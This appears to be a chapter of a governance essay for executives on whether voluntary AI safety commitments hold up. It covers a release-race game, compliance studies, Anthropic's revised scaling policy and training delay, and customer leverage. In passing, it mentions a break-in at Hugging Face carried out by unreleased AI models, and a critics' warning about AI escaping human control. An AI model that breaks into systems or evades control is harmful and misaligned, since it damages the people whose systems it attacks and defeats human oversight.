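A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to criminals, and details of a model's abilities would interest competitors. The Frontier Model Forum therefore limits sharing to a few kinds of information, given confidentially to the teams that can act on them. A CISO can usually describe an attack well enough for others to detect it without revealing which systems it reached.

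For each flaw in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the full description. Nobody can feasibly work out the description from the code, but changing a single letter of the description would produce a different code. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that it hasn't been changed. A developer that wanted to keep its safety thresholds secret until after testing a model could publish a hash of them before the test.

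Another risk is that journalists or competitors may be able to use public-records requests to obtain information a company gives to governments. Meserole asked Congress for clearer rules on this. Until they exist, a company should ask the agency how it will treat a document before sending it.

### Tests for honest engagement

An executive can begin by comparing the company's public statements with its lobbying. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had earlier urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. The two positions may be compatible, because GPT-3 was much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. But a company should have that explanation ready before a journalist asks for it. The comparison has to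 include large political donations by senior executives and the positions of trade associations, which may oppose a bill that the company praises in public.

A company can also test each private request to an official by imagining it on the front page of a newspaper. Some requests have to stay confidential, such as those that describe an unrepaired flaw. But if the only reason for secrecy is that the public would dislike the request, the company shouldn't make it.

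The company should be willing to give officials evidence that weakens its own case. A CISO who asks for a narrow definition of a reportable incident could attach a list of the company's incidents from the past year, marking those the definition would exclude. The definition is too narrow if it excludes the incident that frightened the security team most.

The board should see the company's full lobbying record once a year, including the sums spent, the positions taken and any rule the company helped to weaken. The executive who runs lobbying shouldn't write it alone. The CISO or the risk officer can add a page on whether the rules the company opposed would have made its systems safer.

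## What voluntary action achieves and where it fails

Frontier developers delay launches, invite outside reviewers and share warnings with rivals mostly because they choose to. The argument that such choices are not enough has four premises: caution slows a company down and costs it money, its rivals gain from whatever it gives up, it can revise its promises when they become expensive, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it has kept them. If all this is true, even executives who sincerely want to be careful will do less than they think is right, because they expect someone less careful to take their place.

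### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a powerful model. Each must decide whether to release it now or wait three months for better safeguards. The numbers show how well each company does:

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and the same is true for B. So both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by waiting. Promising each other to wait doesn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the promise.

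If a regulator takes 2 points from any company that releases early, waiting becomes the better choice for A whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 2 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets −1 by releasing and 0 by waiting.

Any penalty above 1 point would deter early release if it were sure to be imposed. If the regulator caught only half of the early releases, the penalty would have to exceed 2 points, so poor monitoring weakens a law as well as a promise. If one point were worth $100 million, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million even with perfect enforcement. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

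The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If only A faced it, A would wait, B would release, and A would end up with nothing. American developers often make this argument about China.

Real companies have reasons to wait that are not in the table. A cautious company may attract better staff or more loyal customers, and a bonus of more than 1 point for waiting would change the outcome as a penalty does. Lawsuits can have the same effect. If an early release had a 10% chance of leading to a judgment with a loss of 20 points, the expected loss would be 2 points.

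Companies also face the same rivals repeatedly. Suppose two companies each wait to release unless the other has released early before, in which case they release early in every later round. The first company to release early gains 1 point once but loses 2 points in every later round. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the chance of another round is always above one in three.

Voluntary action works only if each company can see what the other has done. It also fails if one round of competition can decide the outcome. A developer that expects its next model to build all later ones may think there won't be another round.

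The table also covers only the two companies. If both companies release their models and criminals use them to shut down a hospital, neither score includes the patients' losses.

### What companies did with their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, then looked for evidence each company had published by the end of 2024.

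The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies tended to do well where a promise suited their business. For example, all 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic showed that it had a programme for detecting insiders who might steal a model. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

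A company that scored zero may still have kept its promises. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep security details secret. Some signatories hardly develop models. But two years after the promises, the public often could not tell which companies had kept them.

The study also can't show that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but they might have done the same work without promising to.

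Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, fit the company's role and come with a public report on what the company did. A CTO can follow this advice without waiting for a government to act. The promise "We will protect our weights" becomes useful if the company also commits to having an outside firm test its access controls by June and to publishing the firm's conclusion.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies went further, promising to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). That is a poor result, because publishing a framework was the easiest part of the promise to keep. The published frameworks often committed companies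 to little, as SaferAI's median score of 18% suggests.

Some companies then weakened what they had published. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft framework committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards, while the final version said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research substantially, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the third version of its framework dropped the number. Neither company clearly explained the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies had learned something or wanted more freedom.

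### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It said that if a model became dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, the company would pause until it had them. In February 2026 Anthropic removed that promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a *collective action problem*, in which choices that make sense for each company leave everyone worse off, as in the game above. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

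Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. The company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. The federal government had also lost interest in safety rules. Finally, a company on its own might be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy pointed towards, such as those for RAND's highest level of security.

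Anthropic kept the protections it already had. It also promised a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and a public list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that the Emirati company G42 has promised a similar review. Anthropic's review covers only procedure, so the company could pass it after making a reckless decision, as long as it followed its procedures.

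Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction to the change was rather negative, but that they came to see it more favourably. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think being honest about that is better than keeping a promise nobody will follow.

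They also criticise Anthropic for not correcting the many people who had believed the promise was binding, and warn that other developers may now weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely regard the change as a broken commitment, and some conclude that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

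Anthropic did build safeguards that its policy required, so that conclusion goes too far. But the change is strong evidence that a voluntary promise lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Anthropic had done more than any other developer to popularise such promises, and it withdrew the most important one before the situation it feared had arisen. By the end of May, it had revised the policy three more times. A deployer that relies on a supplier's framework should therefore write the version number into the contract and require notice of any change.

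### Promises that depend on rivals

The February policy replaced the general promise to pause with narrower ones that depend on other companies:

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
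| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

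The first promise will rarely apply, since American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. The second requires good evidence about every leading competitor, including secretive ones. Anthropic itself expects it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations has arisen.

Other companies' conditions, like OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals, let them do less instead. The third version of Google DeepMind's policy lets the company justify a release on the grounds that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible.

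Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses can lower standards across the industry. Suppose company A blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests. Company B releases a similar model that blocks 90, arguing that it adds little to the existing danger. Company A may then lower its own standard to 90, and the next company can use 90 as its starting point. Twice as many dangerous requests now get answered, even though each company has followed its own framework.

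The Frontier Model Forum fairly replies that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if others carry on regardless. A framework can deal with both problems by letting a company relax its extra safeguards in response to a rival, but never below a set minimum. Anthropic's promise to keep its existing protections works this way, although that minimum is lower than the standard Anthropic once set for its future models.

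### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, for its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps. Training will start in January instead of November, according to the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

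Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors don't seem to have minded. Other news may have moved the price, and the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Still, the rise doesn't fit well with the idea that investors always punish caution.

The six-week delay may do little to postpone danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can improve their methods and use them when training begins.

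Another of Anthropic's steps could matter more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The AI Futures Project modelled both:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
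|---|---|---|
| 14 days, if kept up as AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 and for every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. They suggest that how a company uses its newest model matters more than when it starts training the next one.

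However, Anthropic delayed training mainly to improve security and alignment, and six weeks can be enough for useful work. The CISO in the earlier example needed only a month to restrict access to the weights. A fair test of the delay is what has changed by January. For instance, Anthropic could publish how many people had access to the weights before and after the delay.

Outsiders can't yet confirm that Anthropic gave up anything by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The METR staff working inside Anthropic could settle the question if the company let them see the original training schedule and publish their answer.

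OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to verify, because the planned launch did not happen. Both companies gave something up without a court or regulator ordering it, which the simple game would not predict. But each company decided for itself how long to wait and what counted as safe enough, so neither rivals nor governments can rely on those decisions when making their own plans.

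### What employees and critics say

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that voluntary restraint will last. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believe that the most powerful internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees, including researchers, said they feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

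The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common their views are among thousands of employees. But these sources may know of test results that directors and regulators have never seen. A board that reads such a report should ask to meet the staff who run the tests, without their managers present.

Both companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. That would stop customers from misusing them, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, since unreleased models carried it out. A company that keeps a model to itself can also use it to build the next one. In the two-company game, that company would appear to be waiting while gaining much of the benefit of releasing. A promise that covers only public launches therefore does not cover a large part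 of the race.

Outside critics have focused on Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, calls it "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The centre's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that it "joined" the signers, but the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the centre.

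Anthropic did weaken its policy, but it is unfair to say it did so quietly, because it published the new version with a long explanation. Stelling and colleagues contrasted this openness with the unexplained changes at other companies. The accusation about racing is harder to answer. Amodei argues that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer, but every developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

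The signers include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, campaigners who want to pause AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Such a mixed group shows how widely people distrust the company's safety claims, but not what should replace those claims, because pause campaigners and accelerationists would want opposite laws.

### The case for voluntary frameworks

One argument for voluntary frameworks is their speed. Anthropic adopted its first policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. California's SB 53 took effect more than two years after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says its policy made staff treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. By May 2025, before SB 53 required it to have a framework, the company had strengthened its filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons.

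Developers also find out before legislators do that a test has become too easy or that a safeguard doesn't work, and they can change their methods in weeks. If a law had fixed the tests of 2023, companies would now have to run many that no longer reveal anything. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, use the same one across several countries and aim for more than avoiding legal trouble.

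Amodei describes a further benefit, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he says, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible, since developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But Amodei is a chief executive describing his own strategy, and he gives no figures. The effect is also probably weakest for safeguards that recruits can't see or that would delay the work they want to do.

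These are good reasons to let companies work out the methods, but not to let companies ignore those methods. California's law lets large developers write their own frameworks and makes those frameworks binding. The idea came partly from the voluntary policies, so those policies achieved something even where companies later weakened them. But Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate framework for complying with the law, and can leave its more ambitious promises out of that framework.

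Amodei no longer argues for voluntary action alone. He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. He thinks stopping development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. These proposals partly answer Williams and Freund's complaint that a company blaming a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

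Lifland supports much of the proposal but thinks a national law can't make the risk very small. His group thinks doing that would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development soon and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the group is right, even a perfect American law wouldn't solve the problem in the game where only A faces a penalty.

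### What customers can change

A deployer has little influence over how fast its suppliers build new models. Suppose a bank pays $5 million a year to a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue. The developer would lose 0.01% of its revenue if the bank left, and 1% if a hundred such banks did. Agreeing to leave together could also break competition law. Many other customers want the most capable model as soon as possible, which rewards the developer for releasing early.

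Customers have more influence over the product they buy. A bank, for example, can ask for a setting that stops an agent from sending money. Adding the setting can win the bank's business, and the supplier can then sell the feature to other customers. Such requests are more effective when the customer can credibly threaten to leave, so the CTO should keep a second supplier's model tested and ready.

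Buying power works badly against dangers that customers can't see or that harm other people. A bank would notice within weeks if an agent made wrong refunds. It would probably never learn that 300 engineers can copy the model's weights, and if a thief used those weights to attack a hospital, the bank's service might be unaffected. Wang and colleagues expect voluntary measures in general to do little to move markets or reorganise supply chains, which makes coordinated changes harder even for companies that want them.

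Customers can still ask for evidence. A bank could require a supplier to provide its current safety framework, the latest outside review and a list of promises it has weakened in the past year. One bank's questionnaire won't change a developer's plans, but the bank can use the answers to decide which supplier to give access to its payment system. The bank fully controls that access, so it can refuse to connect a model it doesn't trust, however many other companies use it.

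### What an executive can do alone

An executive can complete a task alone when the company controls the result and can afford the cost even if nobody else follows. Other tasks need cooperation or a rule that binds competitors:

| Task | Who has to act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Name risk owners, restrict agents, cut access to weights, report honestly to the board | The company | The benefits don't depend on what competitors do |
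| Publish a model's pass marks before testing it, and let outsiders check the results | The company, with an independent reviewer | A promise that only the company can check convinces few people |
| Delay one launch or training run | The company | It can usually bear a short delay, though rivals may gain |
| Stop criminals from taking the same jailbreak to another model | Several developers | A criminal needs only one model that answers |
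| Agree on common safety tests | Developers, with outsiders who have real votes | Competitors could otherwise choose tests they all pass |
| Keep the whole industry slower for months or years | Governments | Each company gains by breaking ranks, and a private agreement could be illegal |
| Protect weights against the most capable state hackers | The company and national security agencies | No developer can do this alone |
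| Prevent foreign developers from exploiting a domestic slowdown | Several governments | One country's penalties don't bind everyone |

Most of a CISO's work is in the first row, so the collective action problem is a poor excuse for neglecting it. A developer doesn't need an agreement with China to remove a former employee's access to its model weights. If a CTO says the company can't adopt a safeguard because of competition, the board should ask how many days it would take, what it would cost and which rival would benefit. Sometimes the safeguard will take only a week and a small part of the budget.

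When a safeguard really is too costly for one company to adopt alone, its executives should tell the board and the government that they are leaving it out and what rule would let them adopt it. Anthropic has promised that its risk reports will describe the gaps between its own protections and what it recommends for the whole industry, and other developers could do the same. If three competitors each reported that they would accept a 60-day wait as long as the law also bound the other two, legislators would have a specific requirement to write into a bill.
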